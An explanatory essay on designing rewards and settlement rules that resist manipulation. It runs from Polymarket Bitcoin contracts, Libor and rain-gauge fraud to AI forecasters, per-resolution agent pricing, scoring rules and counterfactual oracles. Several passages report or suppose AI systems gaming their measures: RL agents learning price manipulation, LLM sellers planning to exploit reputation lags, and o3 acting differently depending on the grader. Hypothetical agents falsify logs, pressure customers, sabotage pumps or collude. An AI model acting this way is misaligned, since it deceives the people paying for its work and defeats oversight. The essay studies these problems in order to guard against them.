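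The dealer who sets Bitcoin prices cannot tell this purchase from an informed one. But the dealer knows that some late purchases are meant to push the price up, and so raises the price less after all of them. This hurts honest holders of the contract. When a genuine buyer arrives after the price has dipped, the price recovers less than it should, so the contract pays less often. In the paper's numerical example, the formulas imply that a manipulator makes only about 4% of contract purchases, yet the chance of a payout for an ordinary holder who paid 50 cents falls from 50% to 47%.

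The manipulator in the model holds back for the same reason. If pushes became more common, dealers would give late purchases even less weight, and each push would move the price less.

### Evidence from the trading records

Dai and colleagues looked for pushes by comparing trading on Binance before Polymarket offered any of these contracts with trading in the eight weeks after the five-minute contract began. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window, rose by about 50%. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where bettors still thought the result was close to even with ten seconds left as it was in other windows.

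The price then partly reversed, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have moved it permanently. On average, a tenth of the price move in the last ten seconds disappeared within the next ten seconds, and in the near-even windows a quarter of it did. No such reversal occurred before the launch.

The researchers then selected the tenth of windows, 1,613 in all, with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the window. Among these, when bettors had given one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close and the burst went against that side, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. This does not prove intent, since a large late order can change the result whatever the reason for it.

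Hedging, the most obvious innocent reason for the buying, seems a poor explanation. A dealer who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises can buy Bitcoin as protection. But when one side is almost certain to win, small changes in Bitcoin's price barely affect the contract's value, so the dealer has little to protect against. Dealers also build up their exposure gradually through the window, while this buying came in a single burst at the end.

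Because the blockchain records every trade, Dai and colleagues could also see who gained. They counted a wallet as a manipulator's if it took part in at least five of the suspect windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Together these wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect windows and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million of that and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the wallets partly for their profits, which includes some that were just lucky, and because the total leaves out fees and whatever the traders lost on their Bitcoin.

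### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, launched the previous October, settled by the same rule but was largely free of the problem. Trading in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about 7%, and the researchers found no effect on the price and no reversal.

In the model, a push can change the result only when earlier buying and selling have nearly cancelled out, leaving the price close to the line. This happens less often as more orders arrive before the close. If 30% of orders come from informed traders, a push could change the result half the time after one order, but about 7% of the time after twenty.

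Time may not be the whole explanation. If Bitcoin's price moves randomly, it moves about 1.7 times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, which would reduce close finishes by only about two-fifths. The researchers measured the fifteen-minute contract before the five-minute one existed, so traders may not have learned the trick yet. Later, reversals were deeper when both contracts settled together, which may mean that traders still had some incentive to use the trick on the longer contract.

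Dai and colleagues named only one remedy, a longer contract, when they first published their results in June 2026. Bloomberg reported on the paper in July, and two weeks later Polymarket announced a different remedy. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the window closes with the average over the 60 seconds before it opens. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much.

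Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. Trading in the last ten seconds was still 30% above its old level before the change. Afterwards, it was 13% above that level and no longer moved Bitcoin's price. Large late bursts of trading against a 90% favourite won 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% of the time after it, barely more than the 2.0% in ordinary windows.

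The researchers also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in suspect windows before the change and found that they made $8,000 in such windows after it. That comparison probably overstates the reform's effect, because traders selected for good past results usually do worse afterwards, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. The win rates are not affected by this problem.

### The cost of moving an average

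Suppose that every $200,000 of net buying raises Bitcoin's price by one basis point, which is a hundredth of 1%, and that the price falls back within ten seconds. The buyer then loses an average of half the rise on everything they bought. Raising the price by 5 basis points takes $1 million of buying and costs $250. A trader who holds 2,000 contracts and sees the price 4 basis points below the line just before the close can spend $250 to collect $2,000.

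If the contract settles on a 60-second average, a trader who waits for the last ten seconds has to raise the price by 30 basis points to raise the average by 5. That takes $6 million and costs $9,000. Starting a minute before the close and pushing the price up by 5 basis points in each ten-second period is cheaper. It costs 6 × $250 = $1,500, which still leaves the trader a $500 profit.

The shape of the payoff also matters. Suppose the contract instead pays $100 for every basis point by which Bitcoin rises. Pushing the closing price up by m basis points costs 10m² dollars, so the trader's profit is 100m − 10m² dollars, which peaks at $250 with a push of 5 basis points. If the contract uses the average price, the same push costs 60m² dollars, and the most profitable push is less than one basis point.

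| Payoff | Profit from moving the closing price | Profit from moving the 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 if the price ends above the line, nothing otherwise | $1,750 | $500 |
| $100 per basis point | $250 | $42 |

A proportional payoff tempts the trader to push the price a little every time. A yes-or-no payoff creates a much stronger temptation when the result is close, but none when the price is 40 basis points short, because the push would cost more than $16,000. Similarly, a factory that pays its repair agent a bonus for 99% uptime should expect the agent to be tempted to manipulate the result in months when uptime stands at 98.9%.

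In this example averaging multiplies the cost of the push by six. That deters a trader with 1,000 contracts, but the push is still worthwhile for one with 10,000. Dai and colleagues found little sign that real traders had spread their pushes over the whole minute. A push that lasts a minute gives others time to trade against it, and a trader who must start that early cannot be sure the result will be close. The researchers also mention limits on how many contracts one trader may hold, a tax on trades just before settlement, and a randomly chosen closing time.

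### Numbers that people and instruments report

Bitcoin manipulators had to buy Bitcoin, but the banks that set the London interbank offered rate, or Libor, only had to state a number. Libor determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. No bank had to show that it had borrowed at the rate it gave.

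The same banks held derivatives whose value depended on Libor. If eight estimates remained in the average, a bank that raised its estimate by 8 basis points and stayed among the eight raised Libor by one basis point, which is worth $250,000 on a three-month, $10 billion contract. Dropping the extreme estimates did not prevent small changes like this.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million. Its derivatives traders had asked colleagues to raise or lower the interest-rate estimates that the bank submitted. During the financial crisis the bank had also submitted low estimates to avoid looking weak, so people who report a measurement can have a reason to distort it even if they have no bet on the result.

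The British government's Wheatley Review of 2012 proposed tying banks' Libor estimates to real transactions. Regulators eventually replaced Libor. Most versions ended in December 2021, and the dollar panel closed in June 2023. The main American successor, SOFR, is the volume-weighted median interest rate on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. Banks and funds make more than $1 trillion of these loans a day, so anyone who wants to move the rate has to lend or borrow huge amounts on bad terms.

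Measuring an outcome with an instrument avoids relying on the word of someone with a stake in the result, but such a person may still be able to tamper with the instrument. American ranchers can buy federally subsidised insurance that pays when the rainfall recorded in their area over two months is below its historical average, whatever happens on their own land. They gain nothing by neglecting their pasture, which removes one kind of moral hazard, but they can gain by keeping rain out of the gauges. Two ranchers in southeastern Colorado pleaded guilty to having conspired to do this in 2016 and 2017. According to the US Justice Department, the methods included filling gauges with silicone and covering them with pans. The two men agreed to pay about $6.6 million.

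Measuring over two months did not protect against the ranchers' tampering, because leaving a pan on a gauge for sixty days takes no more effort than leaving it there for one. Averaging works only if the manipulator must spend more effort or money to prolong the distortion. An AI agent that can edit a maintenance log can likewise make a false entry once and leave it there, so the remedy is to take away its access to the log.

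### Learning to move a benchmark

A benchmark built from real trades is harder to falsify than an estimate, but a learning algorithm can still find ways to move it. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which one trader has outside holdings whose value depends on such a benchmark. The other traders have no interest in the benchmark and follow very simple rules. Some of the manipulator's strategies are equally simple, and others come from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

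The manipulator did worse on its trades but more than made up for it on its outside holdings. The market's traders as a group gained less from trading, and anyone outside the market who held the opposite position would normally lose too. The researchers had given the manipulator its outside holdings, which correspond to the Bitcoin trader's contracts. The algorithm therefore had to learn only the second trade, which moves the settlement price.

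Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, removed the outside holdings. Their agent began and ended each run of 21 trades owning nothing, so it could profit on average only by moving the price. In their simulated market, doubling the size of an order increased its effect on the price by only about 7%. A trader could therefore drive the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything in a few large orders before the price fell far.

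The agent learned to manipulate this market profitably from a fairly small amount of data, without being given a description of the market. When prices were moderately noisy, it beat a conventional method that started with the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from the same amount of data. The conventional method did better when prices had very little noise, and neither found a way to profit when prices were very noisy.

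Both experiments used simplified markets, and neither agent faced a regulator or a suspicious dealer. But they suggest that an agent trained on profit can learn, without any hint, to manipulate the market that settles a contract it holds if it is allowed to trade there.

### Paying for each resolved case

Companies that sell AI customer-service agents have started to charge for each case the agent resolves. Intercom, for example, launched its agent Fin at $0.99 per resolution, and counted a case as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help. Such a contract still needs a settlement source, an agreed way to determine the outcome, even though it doesn't depend on a market price.

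The agent itself is the worst choice to measure the outcome, because it would be reporting the number that sets its operator's pay, much as the Libor banks submitted rates that affected their own profits. The client also has a stake, because it saves a fee whenever it denies that a case was solved. Customers have no money at stake, but the agent can pressure them to say their case was solved. A separate AI model could read the transcripts, but training may then teach the agent to write transcripts that model rates highly. Where possible, the operator and the client should use a record that neither of them writes, such as the bank's confirmation that a refund has arrived.

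Most customers say nothing at the end, so much of the bill depends on how silence is counted. Suppose that an operator is paid $1 for each case counted as solved, and its agent handles 1,000 cases and solves 600. Of those 600 customers, 150 confirm that their case was solved and 450 leave without saying anything. Of the other 400, 250 complain and 150 give up silently. If silence counts as success, the operator receives $750 for 600 solved cases. It can earn another $100 by making 100 of the complainers give up silently too, perhaps with long forms and repeated questions. If silence counts as failure, the operator receives only $150, and the agent has a reason to pester satisfied customers until they confirm.

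The client could instead treat silence as unknown and phone a random sample of 60 of the 600 silent customers. If 45 of them say the problem is gone, the client pays for 75% of the silent cases, which brings the total bill to $600. With a sample of that size, the bill could easily be $67 too high or too low, but wearing customers down no longer earns anything on average.

A delayed check guards against quick fixes that do not last. If the client pays only when the customer has not come back within 30 days, the agent no longer profits from restarting a faulty router every few days. Customers who have given up don't come back either, so the client still needs the phone calls. An agent that sorts incoming cases could also file a returning customer under a new heading and earn a second fee, so the client should count any further contact about the same product as coming back. A fixed date also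 encourages fixes that last only until day 31. Choosing the date at random, say between day 20 and day 60, has the same effect as a random closing moment for the Bitcoin contract.

Language models appear to notice delays of this kind. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), models played sellers in a simulated online market where buyers could judge them only by reputation. The researchers probed the sellers' reasoning for signs of intent to exploit particular weaknesses. The detection rate was 43.4% for the opening rounds, before feedback had built up, and 16.2% for the lag before a seller's reputation reflects its conduct. The sellers had no explicit instruction to look for these weaknesses. The figures measure intentions, so they do not show how often a model in a real market would act on them.

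### What a longer window costs

Waiting for a better measurement slows learning. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours because it sees immediately how users respond. A customer-service agent that learns only from 30-day results would wait a month to find out whether a change had worked, and by then the product and its customers' questions may have changed.

The results also become noisier, because more unrelated things happen in a month than in a day. Suppose 10% of customers come back within two days because the agent's fix failed, and a better version would halve this to 5%. About 220 cases with each version are enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Now suppose that over 30 days, 30% of customers come back with other questions, whichever version they dealt with. The share who return is then 37% with the old version and 33.5% with the new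 one, and telling them apart takes about 1,500 cases each. The client could ignore returns on other subjects, but then somebody has to judge what each return was about, and the agent may be able to influence that judgement.

Noise makes it harder for an agent to learn tricks as well as good work. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that when prices became too volatile, their agent could not manipulate them. Adding noise on purpose to prevent tricks is still a poor idea, because the agent would also stop learning the job.

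Payment and training can use different windows. A client can pay half the fee after two days and the rest after 30, while the developer trains on the two-day results and checks each version against the 30-day results as they arrive. The right delay depends mainly on how soon bad work becomes apparent. If customers come back within a week after nine out of ten failed fixes, a one-week check catches most failures, and waiting another three weeks adds more noise than information.

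## Rewarding predictions that can change what they predict

People act on forecasts, so a forecaster may change an event without touching a pump or a sensor. Recording the outcome accurately and at the right time therefore does not fully protect a reward for forecasting from the forecaster's influence.

The factory's fee of $300 for each warning that comes true is a poor way to buy forecasts, even from a forecaster with no influence over the pumps, because the forecaster could warn about every pump and lose nothing when most of them kept running. The factory would do better to ask for a probability and charge the forecaster for its errors.

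### Honesty when the forecast changes nothing

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast under which honest reporting maximises expected pay, if the forecast does not affect the event. The best-known example is the squared-error score, also called the Brier score. The forecaster reports a probability r and loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the real probability is p, the expected loss is

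**p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The error term, (r − p)², is zero only when the forecaster reports p. The uncertainty term, p(1 − p), stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. For a pump with a 30% chance of failing, the honest report of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 10% or 50%.

This argument fails when the report can change p. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and zero for a certain one, so a forecaster can lower its own loss by making the event more predictable.

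### A forecast that fulfils itself

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance r that a supplier will go bankrupt this year. A gloomy forecast drives customers away, so the real chance becomes p = 0.2 + 0.6r. Putting this into the squared-error score gives an expected loss of

**p − 2pr + r² = 0.2 + 0.2r − 0.2r²**

A report is self-consistent if it equals the real chance once people have read it. Only 0.5 is self-consistent, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it is also the worst report the forecaster could make.

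| Report r | Real chance p | Error (r − p)² | Uncertainty p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Announcing that bankruptcy is certain adds 0.04 in error but removes 0.09 in uncertainty. The forecaster does equally well by announcing that the supplier is perfectly safe, which is much better for the supplier because its chance of bankruptcy is then 20% instead of 80%.

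Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a self-consistent report a fixed point and ask how close the best-scoring report comes to one. They study strictly proper scoring rules, under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. They prove that for every such rule, there are cases where the best-scoring report is not the fixed point. Leaving aside reports at the extremes, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point if the link between report and event is smooth but otherwise random.

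For the squared-error score and a yes-or-no event, their results limit the gap between the report r and the real chance p to L × |r − 0.5|, where L is the most that p can move per unit of change in r. A small L therefore keeps the forecaster fairly honest, though its report may still be misleading. If p = 0.16 + 0.2r, the fixed point is 20%, but the best-scoring report is 10%, which makes the real chance 18%. The gap of 8 percentage points equals the limit, 0.2 × 0.4.

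A designer who knows L can choose a different scoring rule that brings the best report on a yes-or-no event as close to the real chance as desired. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under squared-error scoring was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities.

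Some events have several fixed points, which are forecasts that would prove correct if published. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, however, the AI gets the lowest squared-error loss by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the real chance about 95%. An honest report of 10% would have kept the bank fairly safe.

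In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits, which let the user penalize a forecaster that fails a check. Chan finds a simple class of scoring rules that deters manipulation when combined with these audits. In the supplier example, an extreme report gains the forecaster 0.05, so if one report in ten gets an effective audit, the penalty must exceed 0.5 to deter such reports.

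### When the forecast decides what people do

Forecasts often matter because people act on them. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A report of 71% triggers the care, so most of these patients survive, but the expected squared-error loss is 0.42. A report of exactly 70% withholds the care and has an expected loss of 0.13. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 70%, even though more patients die without the extra care.

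The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, and choose the course with the lower risk. It can score only the forecast for the course it takes, because nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. If the forecaster honestly reports a risk of 20% with the care and 90% without it, the unit gives the care and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports a risk of 95% with the care, the unit withholds the care and never tests that claim. It scores only the honest 90% forecast, and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

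Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike cannot ensure that a decision-maker who takes the best-looking action gets the best one. Hudson discusses two ways around this. The decision-maker can sometimes choose at random among all the actions, but some of them may be terrible, so a hospital, for example, could hardly do this. Alternatively, the decision-maker can reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is, but then somebody has to put a value on every possible result.

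### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution is to ask at least two forecasters the same questions and give each its score minus the average score of the others. These differences always add up to zero, so a forecaster can gain only what its rivals lose.

Suppose two forecasters both know the true risks in the intensive-care unit. If both report honestly, each receives a penalty of 0.09 if the unit withholds the care and 0.16 if it gives the care. The difference between their penalties is zero either way, so neither gains by steering the unit towards the more predictable course. Each still gains by being more accurate than the other about the risk under the course the unit takes.

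Suppose one of the forecasters claims that the care would leave the risk at 95%. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action, so the unit believes the honest rival's 20% and gives the care. The lying forecaster's expected loss is then about 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the rival. A forecaster that exaggerated the benefits of a bad treatment would also do worse than an honest rival once the unit tried it.

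Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own reports. Averaging two forecasts also leads to the best action, under mild assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. Only zero-sum scoring achieves this without requiring a judgment that some outcomes are better than others, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

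The decision-maker also has to describe its options in detail. If the factory asks only what would happen if it repaired a pump next week, a forecaster can still influence how it does the repair. Adding detail soon makes the list of options long, but the factory can compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the best forecasts. The training took account of how each forecast changed the decision. A model trained without a rival became more accurate about the actions taken, because it steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones, but less accurate about actions in general. The worse its forecast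 for an action, the more it gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, forecasts became more accurate across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

Zero-sum training also reduced steering that a model had already learned. When the two rival forecasts differed slightly, zero-sum training reduced steering faster and more completely than cutting the link between forecasts and decisions, which amounts to training on past events.

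The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. If a rival knows nothing and always says 50%, its loss is always 0.25. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed forecaster's loss doesn't change its incentives, so it again gains by steering.

The scheme also assumes that forecasters can only make predictions. Hudson concedes that a forecaster that can act in other ways has a reason to make its own prediction come true, which would worsen its rivals' scores. Suppose two forecasters both know that a pump has a 5% chance of failing, and one of them can secretly break it. If that forecaster is scored alone, it can cut its expected loss from 0.0475 to zero by predicting a failure and causing it. If it is scored against a rival that still predicts 5%, it gains about 0.90 by doing this, or 19 times as much. Competition therefore makes it more important to prevent forecasters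 from changing the pump settings.

### Collusion between forecasters

Two forecasters cannot both raise their scores by a secret agreement, because the scores add up to zero. With three or more forecasters and a decision-maker who averages their reports, all of them may understate how good the best action is, and no single forecaster can change the decision by telling the truth. In Hudson's analysis, cooperation solves this problem. If a false report leads to a bad decision, the other forecasters can correct the decision together and take points from the one that lied.

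This assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. If one firm runs both forecasters, its total score is zero whatever they report, so lying together doesn't lower it. If the firm also sold replacement pumps, it could have both forecasters warn that repairs would fail. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts truthful when they have an interest in the decision. A factory would probably find it easier to hire forecasters with different owners and no stake in what it buys.

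A similar problem arises when two copies of one model compete, even if neither has an outside stake. A model that expects its copy to report the same forecast will expect a score of zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be honest. Hudson's training procedure avoided this by treating the other copy's forecast as fixed while adjusting the model.

### Traders who can act on the event

A designer sometimes wants forecasts from people or systems that could also cause the event, because they know the most about it. Shi and colleagues looked for scoring rules under which a forecaster never gains by making the owner worse off. They proved that under such rules, an honest forecaster's expected score must depend only on the owner's expected benefit and never fall as that benefit rises. The squared-error score fails because it gives an honest forecaster the same expected score for a pump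 certain to break as for one certain to run.

For a single pump, the factory can keep the squared-error charge and add a bonus if the pump keeps running. The bonus must be at least as large as the biggest possible charge. Suppose the bonus and the biggest charge are both $300, and the pump has a chance p of failing. An honest forecaster loses $300 × p(1 − p) on average and receives an average bonus of $300 × (1 − p), which leaves $300 × (1 − p)². This amount falls as p rises, so the forecaster can't raise its average earnings by breaking the pump.

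The bonus is expensive when there are many forecasters. Each needs its own bonus because any of them might be able to break the pump, so with ten forecasters the factory owes up to $3,000 for every pump that runs. Shi and colleagues found this extra cost.

The bonus does not make self-fulfilling forecasts honest either. If the forecaster in the supplier example earns a bonus of 1 when the supplier survives, its best report is a 0% chance of bankruptcy. That is still 20 percentage points too low, but the forecaster no longer gains by predicting bankruptcy.

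In a market, traders with opposite bets may push the event in opposite directions. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on whether their own project will finish on time and can also help or hinder it. Those who bet on success help and those who bet on failure hinder, so much of the effort is wasted. The two sides usually don't cancel out exactly, and with two equally cautious traders, the net push is towards the less likely result. When the project will probably fail, for example, the trader betting on success has an estimate closer to 50%, where a given effort changes the probability most, and so works harder.

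Traders can also end up favouring the same outcome. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a contract that pays the average of two votes, each 0 or 1, cast by the people who may trade on it. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. Each has private information that determines how they would vote if they voted honestly, and Bob does vote honestly if he does not trade. In the squared-error version of the market, each trader earns the amount by which their price change improves the score.

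Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and Alice raises it to 0.75, which commits her to voting 1. Bob can raise the price to 1 and vote with her, or return it to 0.5 and vote against her, and he earns 0.0625 either way. If she raised the price above 0.75, he would earn more by voting against her, so she stops there. He votes with her, and together they take the largest possible profit from the market, three-quarters of which goes to Alice. They do this without communicating, and Bob's vote doesn't depend on what he knows.

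This can happen even when Bob is unlikely to trade. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest vote would be 1, she gives up the strategy only when he is more than about 95% likely to stay out of the market. The price then becomes an honest estimate of the result. The model is close to a worst case, because each player controls half the outcome. Two copies of an AI model that run a factory and bet on its output could be in a similar position, and each could easily predict the other.

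### How developers train forecasting models

Developers now train language models directly on squared error. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model state the probability of an event and gave it a reward of −(r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. When the model failed to give a valid probability, it received the worst possible reward, −1, under one scheme, and −0.25, the same as for an answer of 50%, under another.

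*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5–10%. But after enough training, a model may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, probably because it has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Developers can limit the drift by stopping training early. A forecaster that had learned to influence events might also give extreme forecasts, so developers can't identify the cause from extreme forecasts alone.

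The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes later projects that trained models on tens of thousands of questions written from news articles. If a question is about the past, the model may have read the answer in its original training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by using questions whose answers are not yet known. The model looks up evidence, makes a forecast and receives its reward once the answer is known. The developers trained a model this way for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and found that its forecasts improved.

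Training on questions about past events doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because the outcomes were fixed before the model saw the questions. If half of a set of similar suppliers went bankrupt and the model reports a probability r of bankruptcy for each, its expected squared loss is (r − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is lowest at r = 0.5. Questions whose outcomes are still undecided are almost as safe, as long as nobody acts on the model's predictions.

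That does not guarantee honesty later. A model trained on past questions could learn to report what it believes or whatever will score best. The two habits give the same answers until the model's forecasts begin to affect events. Hudson lists this as one way a forecaster could become manipulative without having been trained on its own influence. The o3 snapshots that changed their behaviour depending on what they believed about the grader suggest that this possibility deserves attention.

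### When a trusted forecaster keeps learning

Once customers, doctors or managers act on a model's forecasts, its new training data include the effects of its old forecasts. What the model then learns depends on which forecasts the training compares.

Suppose the developer records what happened after each forecast and retrains the model to match the record. In the supplier example, a forecast of 90% leads to bankruptcy 74% of the time, so the next version forecasts 74%. That forecast leads to bankruptcy 64% of the time, and later versions approach the honest answer of 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this retraining leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions, because each round treats the recorded events as given.

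Even then, the starting point can determine which fixed point the model reaches. In the bank example, forecasts that start slightly below 60% fall to 10%, and those that start slightly above it rise to 90%. The intensive-care example has no fixed point. When the forecast risk of death is above 70%, the patients are saved and the forecast looks too high. When it is lower, patients die and it looks too low, so the model would keep moving back and forth across the threshold.

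The training method in *FutureWorld* also gives some protection. It samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers are scored against the same real outcome, so if publishing one of them made the event more predictable, the uncertainty term would fall equally for the whole group, much as it does for rivals under Hudson's scheme.

The protection disappears when different forecasts go to different readers and the training compares their scores. Suppose the model forecasts the fate of a thousand similar suppliers, each with its own customers. Forecasts of 0% and 100% lose 0.20 on average, while honest forecasts of 50% lose 0.25, so the training favours the extremes. An operator that kept whichever version had the best live score would also favour the extremes, and a few hundred forecasts could be enough to reveal the difference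 in scores.

Some developers might prefer to reward a model for matching a later market price, because that price is available before the event's outcome is known. According to the survey, however, such prices reflect traders' mistakes and herding. If traders follow the model's predictions, the model could also earn its reward by moving the price without affecting the event.

The developer could publish some forecasts, withhold others and train the model only on the withheld ones. This is a simple form of training without rewarded consequences, which the next section covers. The developer would also have to keep checking how much influence the model has, because the report that scores best can change as customers' trust changes, even if the reward stays the same. If customers react less strongly to the forecast, so that p = 0.3 + 0.4r, the honest report of 0.5 scores best, but at p = 0.2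 + 0.6r it scores worst. A model that passed its tests while customers were sceptical could therefore begin to gain from extreme forecasts once more customers believed it.

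## Training an agent without rewarding its effects on the world

Training a forecaster only on forecasts that nobody read avoids rewarding it for influencing events, because an unread forecast can't influence them. Other methods apply the same idea to agents that do more than forecast. They all leave some of the agent's effects out of its training signal, but they differ in what the designer has to know and what the agent can no longer learn.

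### Tracing the path from an action to its reward

Researchers analyse these methods with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow into a square comes from something the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a system that picks posts for a reader and is rewarded for clicks. In the paper's diagram, one arrow runs directly from "posts" to "clicks", because people click on what interests them. A second route runs from "posts" through "opinion" to "clicks", because posts can change what a reader believes and so what the reader clicks on. The designers want the system to get clicks by picking posts that interest the reader, without trying to change the reader's opinions.

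Suppose the system shows the posts it expects to get the most clicks, but the reader's opinion turns out as it would have after different posts. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the opinion. They proved that an agent can have such an incentive over a variable only if the causal diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the result to intention, showing that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a path.

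The forecaster's diagram has the same shape, with one path directly from the forecast to the score and another through the event. The repairer's diagram is a single line from pump settings to breakdowns to repairs to the fee. Removing the repairer's access to the settings cuts the line at the start, and paying it a flat fee cuts the line at the end.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. In the supplier example, a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt, so a forecaster that reports 50% gains nothing by controlling the event. A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one, because the method cannot find a path that isn't in the diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists both limits and adds that the analysis assumes a perfectly rational agent.

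The training diagram is the one that matters. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that after training ends, a model receives no more rewards but still acts as if it were receiving them.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle is a forecaster that answers as if nobody would read the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to train one. After the forecaster answers, a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer. Say one time in a hundred, nobody does, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The other 99 times, people read the answer and the forecaster's reward is zero whatever happens.

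The system scores an answer only when nobody reads it, so the forecaster cannot earn reward by using its answer to influence the event. Because the forecaster must answer without knowing whether people will read the answer, it does best by honestly predicting what will happen if nobody does. The draw must stay secret until the forecaster has answered. If the forecaster could tell that people would read an answer, it would have no incentive to make that answer honest.

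Such forecasts work well as warnings. In Hudson's intensive-care example, an ordinary forecaster scores best by understating the risk of death, so that patients go without extra care. A counterfactual oracle reports the 90% risk that patients face when the staff see no forecast, so the patients get the extra care.

The forecasts are less accurate when people's reactions make them come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit was 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if no prediction was published. But a company that would have earned 10 without a prediction earned 13 after the oracle published 10, so published predictions were always too low.

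The harm done by withholding one answer in a hundred depends on what happens when an answer is missing. Suppose the factory gets 10,000 pump forecasts a year, 5% of those pumps will fail unless somebody acts on a warning, and an unexpected failure costs $2,000 more than a planned repair. Withholding 100 forecasts then leads to about five extra unexpected failures and costs $10,000 a year. That is cheap, but it gives the forecaster only about five failures a year to learn from. Withholding more forecasts doesn't improve the tradeoff, because the factory has no warning of any failure that the forecaster learns from. In the intensive-care unit, if forecasts were withheld for 100 of these patients, about 90 would die instead of 20.

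If the factory pays an outside firm for forecasts and scores only one in a hundred, it must also make each charge a hundred times larger to keep the average charge the same. A maximum charge of $300 becomes $30,000, which a small firm may be unable to pay.

When the draw withholds the answer, the staff must also do without it. If they asked a second oracle the same question, the first would be predicting a world in which they read the second's answer. A question such as whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody gives the treatment in the withheld cases.

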